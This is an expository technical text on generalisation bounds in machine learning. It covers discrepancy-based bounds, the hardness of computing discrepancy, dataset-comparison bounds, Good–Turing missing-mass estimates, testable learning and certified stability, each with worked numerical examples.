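In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Write f for the loss and f′ for its slope. Then f(t) equals f(1) minus the slopes added up from t to 1, so the slope at a point s affects f(t) only if t is at or below s. In the average over the population, the slope at s therefore has a weight equal to the probability that t is at or below s. In the average over the training set, its weight is the share of examples at or below s. Subtracting one average from the other gives

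gap = ∫ (share of S at or below s − probability of at or below s) × f′(s) ds,

with s running from 0 to 1. This is an equality, and Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a version for any number of dimensions under a mild continuity condition. To get the product bound, replace every difference in the bracket by the largest one, D*, and add up the sizes of the slopes, which gives V.

The replacement ignores any cancellation between positive and negative differences. For the examples 0.25 and 0.75, the range above 0.75 contributes +0.052 to the gap and the range below it contributes −0.031, leaving 0.021. The bound of 0.25 is about twelve times the gap. For the examples 0.05 and 0.10, the difference is positive almost everywhere, so little cancels and the bound is less than three times the gap.

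With more dimensions, V is the sum of the variation along each coordinate, with the others held at 1, and the joint variation that arises only when two or more coordinates change together. The average of d coordinates has V = 1 for any d, because it has no joint variation. The product of d coordinates has V = 2ᵈ − 1, which is more than a million for 20 coordinates, although both functions stay between 0 and 1.

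For the 0–1 loss, V can be infinite. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the points above the diagonal of a square. To calculate the joint variation, we lay a grid over the square, compute a joint change for each cell from the loss at its four corners, and add up the absolute values. Each cell along the diagonal contributes 1, so the total grows without limit as the grid gets finer. The theorem then gives no information about this simple classifier, however good the dataset is, unless we describe the examples by different coordinates.

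The discrepancy is defined with boxes because too rich a family of shapes would make it useless. If every set counted, the discrepancy between a finite dataset and any continuous distribution would be 1, because the set containing only the training examples holds all the data and has probability zero. According to *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026), discrepancies for triangles, discs and tilted boxes shrink much more slowly with the number of points than those for boxes parallel to the axes, which are enough for most inequalities of this type.

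### What the owner of a dataset can compute

D* compares the dataset with P, so it cannot be calculated from the training set alone. If P were uniform from 0 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 1, the dataset with examples 0.05 and 0.10 would have a discrepancy of 0.5 and the one with examples 0.25 and 0.75 a discrepancy of 1, reversing their ranking.

Whether the owner can calculate V depends on how they describe an example. In the calculation above, the loss was a function of the input t alone, and V was 0 for the model that is always off by 0.5. Someone can know that V is 0 only if they know the correct answer for every input. If the label y is instead treated as a second coordinate, the squared error of a given model is a known function of t and y, so anyone can compute its variation. But this variation covers the whole square of pairs (t, y), including pairs that never occur. For the perfect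 model, which answers t, the function is (t − y)² and V is 4. With the examples 0.25 and 0.75, the bound is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the largest loss possible, although the model never makes an error.

Kawaguchi and colleagues find the same contrast in linear regression. If the labels follow a linear rule plus noise, their V depends on the difference between the learned weights and the unknown true ones, and is zero when the two are equal. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, V depends on the size of the learned weights, which the owner can compute from the model.

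The theory can still guide training. Kawaguchi and colleagues reason that V falls if the model ignores features that don't affect the label. They therefore made two copies of each training image, masked a different random patch in each, and penalised the network for giving the copies different answers. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 2.61 per cent, against 3.19 per cent when they masked a single copy without the penalty, and 3.79 per cent for standard training. Others had already used similar penalties on intuitive grounds, so the improvement is only weak evidence for the theory. The improvement was measured on test images, and the bound gave no figure for the error.

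The theorem allows any **representation**, meaning any rule that turns an example into d numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the loss is a function of those numbers. Suppose we choose the 0–1 loss as the representation, so that each example becomes 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. The loss then has V = 1, and D* is the difference between the population's error rate and the training set's. If those rates are 7 and 2 per cent, the bound and the gap are both 5 points. Kawaguchi and colleagues use this example to show that the theorem is tight, since no smaller bound could be true. But the bound is also circular, because computing it requires the population risk. Their full theorem takes the lowest bound over all representations, so for the 0–1 loss its right-hand side is the size of the gap. The theorem becomes informative only with a representation for which there are separate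 grounds to think that V and D* are both small.

### How the random draw returns

The usual reason to think D* is small is that the examples are i.i.d. In one dimension, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then implies that D* is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, the same formula as Hoeffding's for a single model. With 50,000 examples, at least 95 per cent of datasets have a D* of at most 0.0061, and on those datasets the gap of every model is at most V times 0.61 percentage points. Because the probability is only over the dataset and V is computed for the trained model, the bound still holds if one chooses the model after seeing the data.

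In the previous section's terms, a discrepancy of at most ε means that the dataset is ε-representative for a class of simple rules, each of which asks whether an example lies in a given box. Bounding the discrepancy through the random draw therefore relies on uniform convergence again, over boxes instead of neural networks. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that in d dimensions D* is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(d/n), and they quote a constant of 10 for uniform distributions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with that constant and 50,000 images the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because no discrepancy exceeds 1. The bound becomes informative at about 307,000 images, before multiplying by V.

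Deliberately chosen points can have a lower discrepancy than independent random draws. In one dimension, 50,000 evenly spaced points have a D* of 0.00001, hundreds of times less than the limit for random ones. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a result that datasets with unusually low discrepancy exist for any P, but constructing one requires knowing P.

A network can learn a representation with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, but the i.i.d. bound no longer applies directly, because the representation depends on every training example. For example, if the representation is the loss of the memorising algorithm from the first section, it maps every stored example to 0 and half of the population to 1. The discrepancy is then 0.5 on every possible dataset, whereas the formula would have limited it to 0.0061 on 95 per cent of them if the representation had been fixed beforehand.

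To fix this, Kawaguchi and colleagues choose in advance a set of representations that contains any that training might produce. They pick finitely many members so that every representation in the set is close to one of them, and apply a union bound to those members. The number of members picked is called the covering number, and its logarithm enters the bound. The bound therefore depends on the size of a class again, but the class now consists of representations instead of whole models.

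### The cost of computing a discrepancy

Even if P were known, the discrepancy would be hard to calculate. Take the uniform distribution on a cube, the case that researchers in numerical integration have studied most. The discrepancy is a maximum over infinitely many boxes, but *Finding Low Star Discrepancy 3D Kronecker Point Sets Using Algorithm Configuration Techniques* (2026) explains why checking finitely many is enough. Only boxes whose outer corner lies on the grid drawn through the points' coordinates can reach the maximum. The best known exact algorithm, published by David Dobkin, David Eppstein and Joseph Mitchell in 1996, takes a number of steps that grows like n to the power 1 + d/2 for n points in d dimensions. With 50,000 points in two dimensions, that is about 2.5 billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. In ten dimensions it is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ steps, which would take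 a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second about 500 years.

Faster methods exist, but they give lower bounds on the discrepancy, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. *Heuristic Approaches to Obtain Low-Discrepancy Point Sets via Subset Selection* (2023) describes the best of them, which moves around the grid and reports the largest difference it finds. This value is often the true discrepancy but can be too low, so it can show that a dataset's discrepancy is high but not that it is low.

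Several theorems suggest that no fast exact method exists in high dimensions. Michael Gnewuch, Anand Srivastav and Carola Winzen proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method would imply that P equals NP. Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues proved a stronger limit in *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension* (2011). The running time must grow like n to a power proportional to d, unless some algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in 2^k steps, where k grows more slowly than the number of variables. The exponential time hypothesis is the assumption that no such algorithm exists. *Calculation of Discrepancy Measures and Applications* (2014) relied on this hypothesis and on P ≠ NP to argue that a much faster method is unlikely.

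That hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm, which *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. The stronger limit on computing discrepancy relied on the hypothesis and is no longer supported, but the NP-hardness result doesn't depend on it. Nothing changes in practice yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

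### An exact formula for neural networks

The 2017 paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues uses one kind of model and one loss, so it needs neither boxes nor variation. The previous section gave its formula for a model with a single weight. The full theorem covers networks whose units either pass a value on or output zero (ReLU units), with or without max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values.

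A path through such a network runs from one input number through one unit in each layer to the output. The path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Its feature is the input number if every unit on the path is active, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of weight times feature over all paths. For instance, an active path with input 2 and weights 3 and 0.5 has a path weight of 1.5 and adds 3 to the output. A deep network is thus a linear model in its path features, although these features depend on what the network has learned.

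Expanding the squared error then works as it did for one weight. For a network with one output, let w be the list of path weights. The formula is

gap = wᵀGw + 2vᵀw + c.

Here G is a matrix whose entry for each pair of paths is the population average of the product of their features minus its training average. The vector v has one entry for each path, which is the training average of the feature times the label minus its population average. The number c is the population average of the squared label minus its training average.

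The formula shows that a network with large path weights can have a small gap. Suppose there are two paths, v and c are zero, and the only mismatch between S and P is that the squared feature of path 1 averages 0.1 more in the population. A network with path weights 0 and 10 has a gap of 0 because it doesn't use path 1. A bound based only on the length of w would allow a gap of 0.1 × 10² = 10.

Kawaguchi and colleagues concede that an equality is easy to get, since the gap always equals itself. They defend theirs on the grounds that it supports the same practical advice as earlier bounds, to keep the path weights small, and makes that advice more precise.

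To bound G, v and c, which contain unknown population averages, they again assume i.i.d. draws. As before, the difficulty is that the path features depend on the whole training set. They therefore train the network normally on part of the data, then freeze the pattern of active units and continue to train the path weights on all of it. The features of the examples left out of the first phase are then independent, and a high-probability bound follows from standard inequalities for averages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed competitive with ordinary training even when the first phase used a small fraction of the 50,000 images. However, the bound applies only to networks trained in these two phases, and one must set limits on the size of the features in advance.

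### Replacing the population with a second dataset

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give bounds that do not involve an unknown population distribution P. They compare a training set with a second finite dataset, on which someone will later use the model, and ask how different the two are.

Their simplest theorem concerns linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. The training algorithm is **minimum-norm interpolation**, which returns the shortest weight vector that fits every training example exactly. The distance between the datasets, written Δ here, depends only on their inputs. Δ² is the largest average squared output that a weight vector of length 1 can produce on the second dataset if it outputs zero on every training input. If the second dataset has only one input, Δ is the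 distance from that input to the nearest linear combination of training inputs.

Let f be the shortest weight vector that fits the training set, and let g be the shortest that fits both datasets. If both exist, then

average squared error of f on the second dataset ≤ Δ² × (length of g squared − length of f squared).

The proof has three steps.

1. Both f and g fit the training set, so their difference g − f outputs zero on every training input.
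2. On the second dataset g gives the correct labels, so the errors of f are exactly the outputs of g − f. By the definition of Δ, their average square is at most Δ² times the squared length of g − f.
3. Because f is the shortest vector that fits the training set, g − f is at right angles to it. Otherwise some point on the line through f and g would be shorter than f and fit just as well. By Pythagoras, the squared length of g − f is the squared length of g minus that of f.

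In a two-dimensional example, the true weights are (1, 1) and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is f = (1, 0). The second dataset has one input, (cos θ, sin θ), which has length 1 and is at an angle θ to the training input. Its label is cos θ + sin θ. The model predicts cos θ, so its squared error is sin²θ.

The only vectors of length 1 that output zero on (1, 0) are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared output on the new input is sin²θ, so Δ² = sin²θ. If θ is not zero, only g = (1, 1) fits both examples. Its squared length is 2 and that of f is 1, so the bound, like the error, is sin²θ. This is 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Tengyuan Liang and Recht proved in 2023 that the error and the bound are always equal for a single new input.

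With several new inputs, the bound can exceed the error. Suppose there are three weights, the training example is (1, 0, 0) with label 1, and the new inputs are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so Δ² = 2. If the true weights are (1, 0, 1), the average error is 0.5 and the bound is 2. If they are (1, 1, 0), the training set and the bound are the same, but the average error is 2. Raginsky and Recht prove more generally that no smaller multiple of the increase in squared length would bound the error for every labelling that fits the training set.

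The owner can calculate Δ as soon as the new inputs arrive, without their labels. But the length of g depends on the labels, so the error can be large even when Δ is small. In the two-number example, if the new input is only 5 degrees from the training input, Δ² is 0.0076. If its label then differs by 1 from the model's prediction, the squared error is 1, and the squared length of g exceeds that of f by 132. To guarantee a small error before seeing the labels, one must assume that fairly short weights fit the future data too. This assumption plays the same role as the prior over functions in the previous section's example of the cubic and the straight line.

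Raginsky and Recht also treat models that don't fit their data exactly. For these models, the error on the second dataset exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a constant times the squared difference between the two datasets' gradients, which measure how the average loss changes with the model. They evaluate both gradients at the model that is best for the second dataset, so calculating the difference requires that dataset's labels. The theorem also guarantees only that some model with the lowest training loss does well. A large network usually has many models with that loss, and training may have found a different one.

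### From fixed datasets to random ones

The theory uses random draws only in its last step. Suppose that the training examples and the new example are i.i.d., that no input is longer than 1, and that some weight vector f* fits every possible example. The new example then has the same distribution as the next training example. By the theorem, the expected error after m examples is at most the expected increase in the squared length of the learned weight vector when the training set grows from m to m + 1. When we add these increases for m from 1 to n, the intermediate lengths cancel, so the sum is at most the squared length of f*. For at least one m up to n, the expected error is therefore at most that squared length divided by n. If the squared length of f* is 2 and n is 100, the bound is 0.02.

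The result is an average over datasets, and it holds for some training-set size up to 100, not necessarily for 100 itself. Someone who wants a probability for their own dataset still needs the kinds of guarantee described in the first section. Raginsky and Recht add that not every statistical bound separates in this way. PAC-Bayesian bounds and those based on Rademacher complexity have no straightforward version without probability.

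Their theorem on classification comes closest to giving a number that the owner can compute. A hard-margin support vector machine returns the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. The theorem concerns the models we get by removing each example in turn and retraining on the others. If no input is longer than 1, the share of these models that misclassify their removed example is at most the squared length of the original weight vector divided by n, the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and a squared length of 50, at most 50 of the 1,000 models can misclassify the example they didn't see. The bound involves no probability, and both numbers come from the dataset.

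However, the count concerns examples already in the dataset, and models each trained without one of them. Extending it to new examples requires the i.i.d. assumption, and the result is again an average over datasets. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved the inequality for i.i.d. data by 1974. Raginsky and Recht point out that the argument does not need that assumption, and that averaging at the end still gives the best possible rate.

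### Whether anyone can verify the i.i.d. assumption

Raginsky and Recht write that the probabilistic assumptions of learning theory "cannot be verified even in principle". They distinguish claims that anyone can check, such as the size of a sample or the difference between two measured error rates, from claims about an infinite population that nobody observes. They also object to how people use the label "out-of-distribution". When a model fails on new data, people blame a change of distribution, and when it succeeds, they credit the model with adapting to one, without having measured the distributions in either case.

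No dataset can contradict the i.i.d. assumption outright. Any list of n different examples could have been drawn i.i.d. from the distribution that gives each of them probability 1/n, which produces that exact list with a tiny but positive probability. The assumption also covers examples that don't exist yet.

Data can still make the i.i.d. assumption very hard to believe. If a file contains 5,000 frogs followed by 5,000 trucks, the chance that i.i.d. draws came in that order is less than one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹. One has to either give up the assumption or accept that something extremely improbable happened, which is the choice Bowley described to Neyman. But shuffling the file would remove this evidence without making its pictures any more like future ones, so an order that looks random is only weak support for the assumption.

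Raginsky and Recht's assumptions are no easier to confirm in advance than a claim about P, because the second dataset doesn't exist yet. But once new inputs arrive, anyone can calculate their distance from the training inputs, and once the labels arrive, anyone can calculate the increase in length. It is then possible to check a claim that both would be small, whereas a claim about P can't be checked however much data arrive. Sometimes the randomness comes from a procedure that people carry out themselves, as when they use a random number generator to divide a file into training and test examples. They then know how the draw took place without assuming anything about how the world produced the data.

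## Checking a training set with the data in hand

For one simple kind of learner, the training set alone is enough to estimate the model risk. Suppose a warehouse program looks up products by their codes in a table of 1,000 labelled orders. Like the memorising algorithm in the first section, it has a training error of 0, but it gets every code outside the table wrong. Its model risk is therefore the probability that the next order has a code that isn't in the table, which statisticians call the **missing mass** of the sample.

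### Counting the values seen once

During their wartime work on the Enigma ciphers, I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to estimate the probability that a new example has a value absent from the sample. The estimate is the number of examples whose value occurs exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If 400 of 1,000 orders have a code that no other order shares, the estimate is 40 per cent, and if 50 do, it is 5 per cent.

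The reason is that, if the orders are i.i.d., each one is a fresh draw relative to the other 999. Its code is missing from a table of those 999 exactly when the code occurs once in the full sample. The share of orders whose code occurs once is therefore the average result of 1,000 trials, each checking a new order against a table of 999. Each table has one order fewer than the full sample, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n.

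Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a margin for the estimate that holds for any distribution over a finite or countable set of values. With probability at least 1 − δ over i.i.d. draws, the missing mass is within

(1 + √2) √( ln(4/δ) / n )

of the Good–Turing estimate, with an extra 1/n allowed on the lower side. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 16 points. With 400 singletons the model risk is then between about 24 and 56 per cent, and with 50 singletons it is at most 21 per cent. With 100,000 examples the margin falls to 1.6 points.

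The estimate is usually much better than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error over all distributions between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 1,000 examples is a typical error of 2.5 points. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error gives a margin of about 11 points at δ = 0.05, compared with 16 from the formula above. At δ = 0.001 it gives 79 points, compared with 22 from the formula.

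The i.i.d. condition matters more here than in most of the earlier examples, because deleting or copying records can change the estimate without changing the lookup table or its risk. If a clerk deletes repeated orders before handing over the file, just as makers of image collections sometimes remove duplicates, every remaining code is a singleton and the estimate rises to 100 per cent. If the clerk instead pastes the file in twice, there are no singletons and the estimate is 0.

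Small risks are also hard to estimate in relative terms. If a sample of 1,000 has no singletons, the missing mass might be 0 or 0.01 per cent, and both cases usually produce the same data. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

### Similar inputs and memorised exceptions

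Photographs practically never repeat exactly, so every image in a typical collection appears only once, and Good–Turing estimates that the next image has about a 100 per cent chance of being new. That is also how often a lookup table would fail, but it is uninformative about a network, which also gets new images right.

The table becomes more like a real learner if it also answers correctly for any input similar to a stored one. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same leave-one-out trick still works, with a mean squared error of order 1/n, for any notion of similarity fixed before seeing the data. The result does not cover a notion of similarity that a network learns from the same examples.

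For the similarity table, leaving out one example at a time can also track the fitted model's error better than the algorithm's average error, the reverse of what the section on the two risks found for cross-validation of least squares. Suppose one "hub" input has probability 1 in 1,000 and resembles every other input, while the others are too numerous to repeat and do not resemble one another. A table built from 1,000 examples has a model risk of 0 if the sample contains the hub and nearly 100 per cent if it does not. Leaving out one example at a time gives the right answer in both cases. The algorithm risk is 37 per cent, the share of samples without the hub. If the hub's probability were 2 in 1,000, the algorithm risk would be 14 per cent, but a sample without the hub would look the same. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) proves more generally that no estimator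 of the average missing mass converges uniformly over all distributions.

This cannot happen with exact matching. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a theorem that the missing mass exceeds its average over datasets of n examples by more than ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n). With 1,000 examples, the missing mass is more than 5.5 percentage points above its average in at most 5 per cent of datasets.

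Feldman and colleagues bounded the mean squared error in estimating a related quantity, the probability that a new example resembles some value seen exactly k times. Their bounds contained a term in ln n, and they asked whether it was necessary. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) shows that it is not, and that for k up to n/2 the worst-case mean squared error is of order √k/n. For n = 1,000 and k = 1, Yi's bound is 0.024, compared with 0.057 from the earlier results. The estimator can fail when k = n. If all n examples have the same value, the probability of a value seen exactly n times is 1, but removing any example leaves a value seen n − 1 times, so the estimate is 0.

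The main application in Feldman and colleagues is a learner that trains an ordinary classifier and then stores every training example the classifier gets wrong, so its training error is 0. It gets a new example wrong only if the classifier does and the example is not stored. The natural estimate of its error on new examples is therefore the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong and that occur only once. If a classifier trained on 10,000 examples gets 800 wrong, and 500 of those occur only once, the learner's estimated error is 5 per cent.

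This estimate is reliable if the classifier comes from a class with a small VC dimension d, since its mean squared error is then at most of order d ln(n/d)/n. For richer classes it can fail, even when the classifier's own training error is close to its population risk. For example, if a network fits its training data perfectly, there are no mistakes to count, so the estimate is 0 whatever the true risk.

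### Testing what a learner assumes

Another approach is to check whether the data satisfy the conditions under which a learning algorithm is known to work. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced this approach, now called **testable learning**. Its main example is the class of half-spaces, rules that answer yes on one side of a flat boundary. Some of the labels may be wrong, so the aim is a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best half-space. Fast algorithms for this exist, but their guarantees hold only if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

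No finite sample can establish that the inputs are Gaussian. Take 10²⁴ points drawn from a Gaussian and let the population consist of just these points, all equally likely. This population is as far from Gaussian as possible in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event, because a Gaussian gives any finite set of points probability zero. Yet a sample could reveal the difference only by containing a repeated point, and the chance of a repeat among 50,000 draws is below one in a hundred trillion. Testing whether strings of d bits are uniformly distributed is possible but takes on the order of 2^(d/2) examples, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

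Rubinfeld and Vasilyan ask for less. They pair a learner with a **tester** that either accepts or rejects the data, and require two properties:

- **completeness**: if the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability;
- **soundness**: for every distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's classifier misses its error guarantee.

Under this definition, the tester may accept the population of 10²⁴ points because a learner designed for Gaussian inputs works well on it. The only departures from the Gaussian that matter are those that would make this particular learner perform poorly.

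For half-spaces, the tester uses **moments**, which are averages of products of input coordinates, such as the mean of x₁, of x₁² or of x₁x₂x₃. It computes all the moments up to some degree from the data and rejects if any is too far from its Gaussian value. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to four, far fewer than 10¹⁵.

A one-dimensional example shows why moments can be enough. Consider the rule that answers 1 if x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. The rule lies between the polynomials 0 and x⁴/81 everywhere, because x⁴/81 is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the rule answers 1. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of x⁴ is 3, so the average of x⁴/81 is 3.7 per cent. Any population with the same fourth moment has the same average, so it puts at most 3.7 per cent of its probability on x ≥ 3. That is also the most the constant 0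 can err on average, since it differs from the rule only there. Using only the second moment would give a bound of 11 per cent.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every half-space has a good polynomial approximation on any population whose low-degree moments nearly match the Gaussian's. Once the tester has accepted, the learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, and turns it into a yes-or-no classifier. Since some polynomial is close to the best half-space, the fitted one does nearly as well. (Both steps work on data from which extreme inputs have been removed, because a few of them could make the moments meaningless.)

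The guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class. If the best half-space is wrong on 30 per cent of examples and ε is 5 points, a classifier that is wrong on 35 per cent satisfies the guarantee.

### What acceptance is worth

Soundness, like the bounds in the first section, concerns random draws of the data. It limits the joint probability that the tester accepts and the classifier is bad. Someone whose data have passed wants to know the probability that the classifier is bad given acceptance, which can be much higher. Suppose the joint probability is at most 0.05 and the tester accepts 6 per cent of datasets drawn from the population. Up to five sixths of the accepted datasets can then give a bad classifier.

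| Share of datasets the tester accepts | Largest possible share of bad results among them |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 6% | 83% |

If the assumption about the inputs is true, the top row applies to the owner, by completeness. The bottom row describes populations that violate the assumption and whose datasets the tester nearly always rejects, but the few it accepts may be the misleading ones. The acceptance rate depends on the unknown P, so the owner cannot determine it from one dataset. Getting from the joint probability to the conditional one therefore takes some judgement about P, as it did for the earlier check that flagged bad datasets.

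A smaller δ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With δ = 0.001 and an acceptance rate of 6 per cent, at most 1.7 per cent of accepted results are bad. But for another population the acceptance rate could be 0.1 per cent, and then every accepted result could be bad.

### How far testable learning has come

Some assumptions take a very long time to test. For convex sets under Gaussian inputs, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that any tester and learner together need time exponential in the number of coordinates d, whereas a learner that trusts the assumption needs time of roughly d to the power √d. The difficulty is that convex sets are very flexible in high dimensions. Take a population of exponentially many points drawn from a Gaussian, each with a random label. Practically none of these points lies in the convex hull of the others, so some convex set fits all the labels perfectly, and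 if the tester accepts, the learner must be nearly perfect too. But a learner that has seen only a small share of the points can only guess the other labels, so the tester must reject. The tester must also accept a sample of the same size from a true Gaussian with random labels, which looks identical.

The results are better for half-spaces. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) lists the current results, which include testable learners for them that run in about d^(1/ε²) time. That matches what is possible for a learner that relies on the assumption without testing it, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so nobody could run such a method on CIFAR-10.

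Bun and colleagues also point out that a tester of this kind only has to compare how often each function in a fixed, limited family of yes-or-no functions returns yes on the data and under the reference distribution. If the family has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to detect any difference larger than ε, even where testing the whole distribution is impossible. They use this to derive testable learners for half-spaces and decision trees that return a model from the class itself, provided the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

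Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that any class that is testably learnable with such label requests can also be learned from random examples alone, under the assumed distribution, in at most polynomially more time. Problems that are hard for ordinary learners under the assumption therefore stay hard for testable learners, even with label requests.

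In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (November 2026), Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues apply the idea to a related problem, deciding whether the labels follow a half-space at all. Their procedure can answer yes, answer no, or decline because the inputs are not the kind it was designed for. Under any distribution, its yes or no is wrong with probability at most 1/4. It needs on the order of d^(2/3) label requests, compared with roughly d for a method that makes no assumptions. An older test for Gaussian inputs uses about √d examples, but they found that stretching the Gaussian by an arbitrarily small constant factor in some directions raises the required number to at least order d^(2/3).

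*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) studies a **certifier**, which is related to the tester and computes a number from unlabelled inputs, intended as an upper limit on a learner's error. In the paper's basic example, all but a few inputs share one label. If there are a million equally likely inputs and at most 1,000 exceptions, a learner that predicts the most common label it has seen is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time on average after a single example. Certifying an error that low takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled inputs, because the learner would do badly on a population concentrated on the exceptions, and detecting such a population requires seeing repeated inputs. The paper's definition of a sound certifier requires only that its average over random datasets is at least the learner's average error, so the certificate may be too low on a particular dataset.

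### Certifying stability on the observed dataset

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) begins with a property of the dataset in hand, the **dataset-specific stability** of the algorithm at the training set S. With the seed fixed, this is the largest change in loss on any test example that can result from replacing one example in S with any other possible example and retraining. The paper also defines a version that averages over test examples instead of taking the worst one.

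Retraining for every possible replacement is infeasible, so Abstract Gradient Training bounds the effect. At each training step, it computes an interval for each weight that contains the weight's value for every dataset that differs from S in at most k examples. Passing a test example through the network with the final intervals in place of weights gives an interval for the loss. The width of that interval is an upper limit on how much replacing k examples can change the loss. This part is a proof about this dataset, algorithm and seed, and involves no probability.

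It does not bound any generalisation gap, however, because the algorithm might be stable near S and erratic elsewhere. So they smooth. Let ε(S*) be the stability at another dataset S* that differs from S in k examples, and discount it by e^(−k/√n). The largest discounted value over all datasets is

B(S) = maximum over S* of ε(S*) e^(−k/√n).

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A classical swapping argument shows that the gap averaged over datasets is at most the stability averaged over datasets, and B(S) is never smaller than the stability at S.
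2. Replacing one example in S changes the distance to every other dataset by at most one, so it changes B(S) by a factor of at most e^(1/√n).
3. A function of i.i.d. examples that changes so little with each example is rarely far below its average. With probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of S, the average of B over datasets is at most 3.9 times the B(S) that was computed.

Hence, with that probability, the average gap is at most 3.9 × B(S). For example, suppose that n = 500, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the certificate limits the stability to 0.02 for every dataset within 100 replacements of S but covers no others. At 101 replacements the discount is already 0.011, which is below 0.02, so B(S) is 0.02 and the average gap is at most 7.7 points.

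The left-hand side is the algorithm's average gap over all datasets of size n, and the observed dataset only supplies the estimate. A small average gap need not mean a small gap on the data in hand. Suppose an algorithm ignores its training set and always returns the memorised table for one particular dataset S₀, whose labels are coin flips as in the first section. Its stability is 0 everywhere and its average gap is 0, but someone whose training set is S₀ will see a training error of 0 and have a model risk of 50 per cent.

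In an appendix, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bound the gap for the observed dataset, again with high probability over draws. This bound is much looser because it multiplies the worst-case stability over all datasets by about √(2n ln(1/δ)). With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the factor is 56, and a limit of 10 points would require a worst-case stability below 0.0008. They call the bound a first step and say that certificates for the observed dataset's gap may matter more in practice.

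Their experiments are small by current standards. In one, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, using 500 images reduced to 50 numbers each. Others put a small network on top of frozen features from an image model or a language model. Certifying 100 values of k for a model trained on 500 examples for 100 steps took 2.6 seconds on MNIST and 2.0 seconds on the language-model features. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other proven bounds. One popular alternative, which estimates its constants numerically, repeatedly fell below the true gap on a toy problem. The certified bounds grew looser in deeper networks because the intervals widen at each layer.

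The experiments also used validation examples, 1,000 for MNIST and 500 for the language-model features, to average the certified loss changes. The two sources of failure, each allowed a 5 per cent probability, reduce the overall confidence to 90 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 1,000 MNIST examples would give the trained model's error rate to within 4.3 points at 95 per cent confidence. The certificate adds information about the algorithm. Luo and Barber's limit on black-box tests does not rule this out, because the certificate is computed by examining every training step.

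### No formula for all algorithms and distributions

All the successful checks so far use some knowledge of how the learner works. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some extra information of this sort is needed in the **overparameterised setting**, where the examples are too few for any algorithm to learn every distribution under consideration. In that setting, no bound computed from the training set and the trained model alone is uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution.

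To see why, take 1,000 equally likely inputs and a class that contains every way of labelling them yes or no. Choose the true labelling at random and draw 500 examples. Now compare two algorithms:

- The lucky algorithm has one favourite labelling, which it returns whenever the data allow it, and the favourite happens to be the true one. Its model risk is 0.
- The guessing algorithm returns a random labelling that fits the examples. About 607 inputs are missing from the sample, and it gets half of them wrong, so its model risk is about 30 per cent.

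Either way, the model fits the training set perfectly and is equally likely to be any labelling that does, and the pair of training set and model has exactly the same distribution in both cases. A formula that uses only this pair cannot distinguish the two algorithms. If it gives 15 per cent, it is 15 points off for both, and any other answer is further off for one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the guesser, so it is about 30 points too high for the lucky algorithm.

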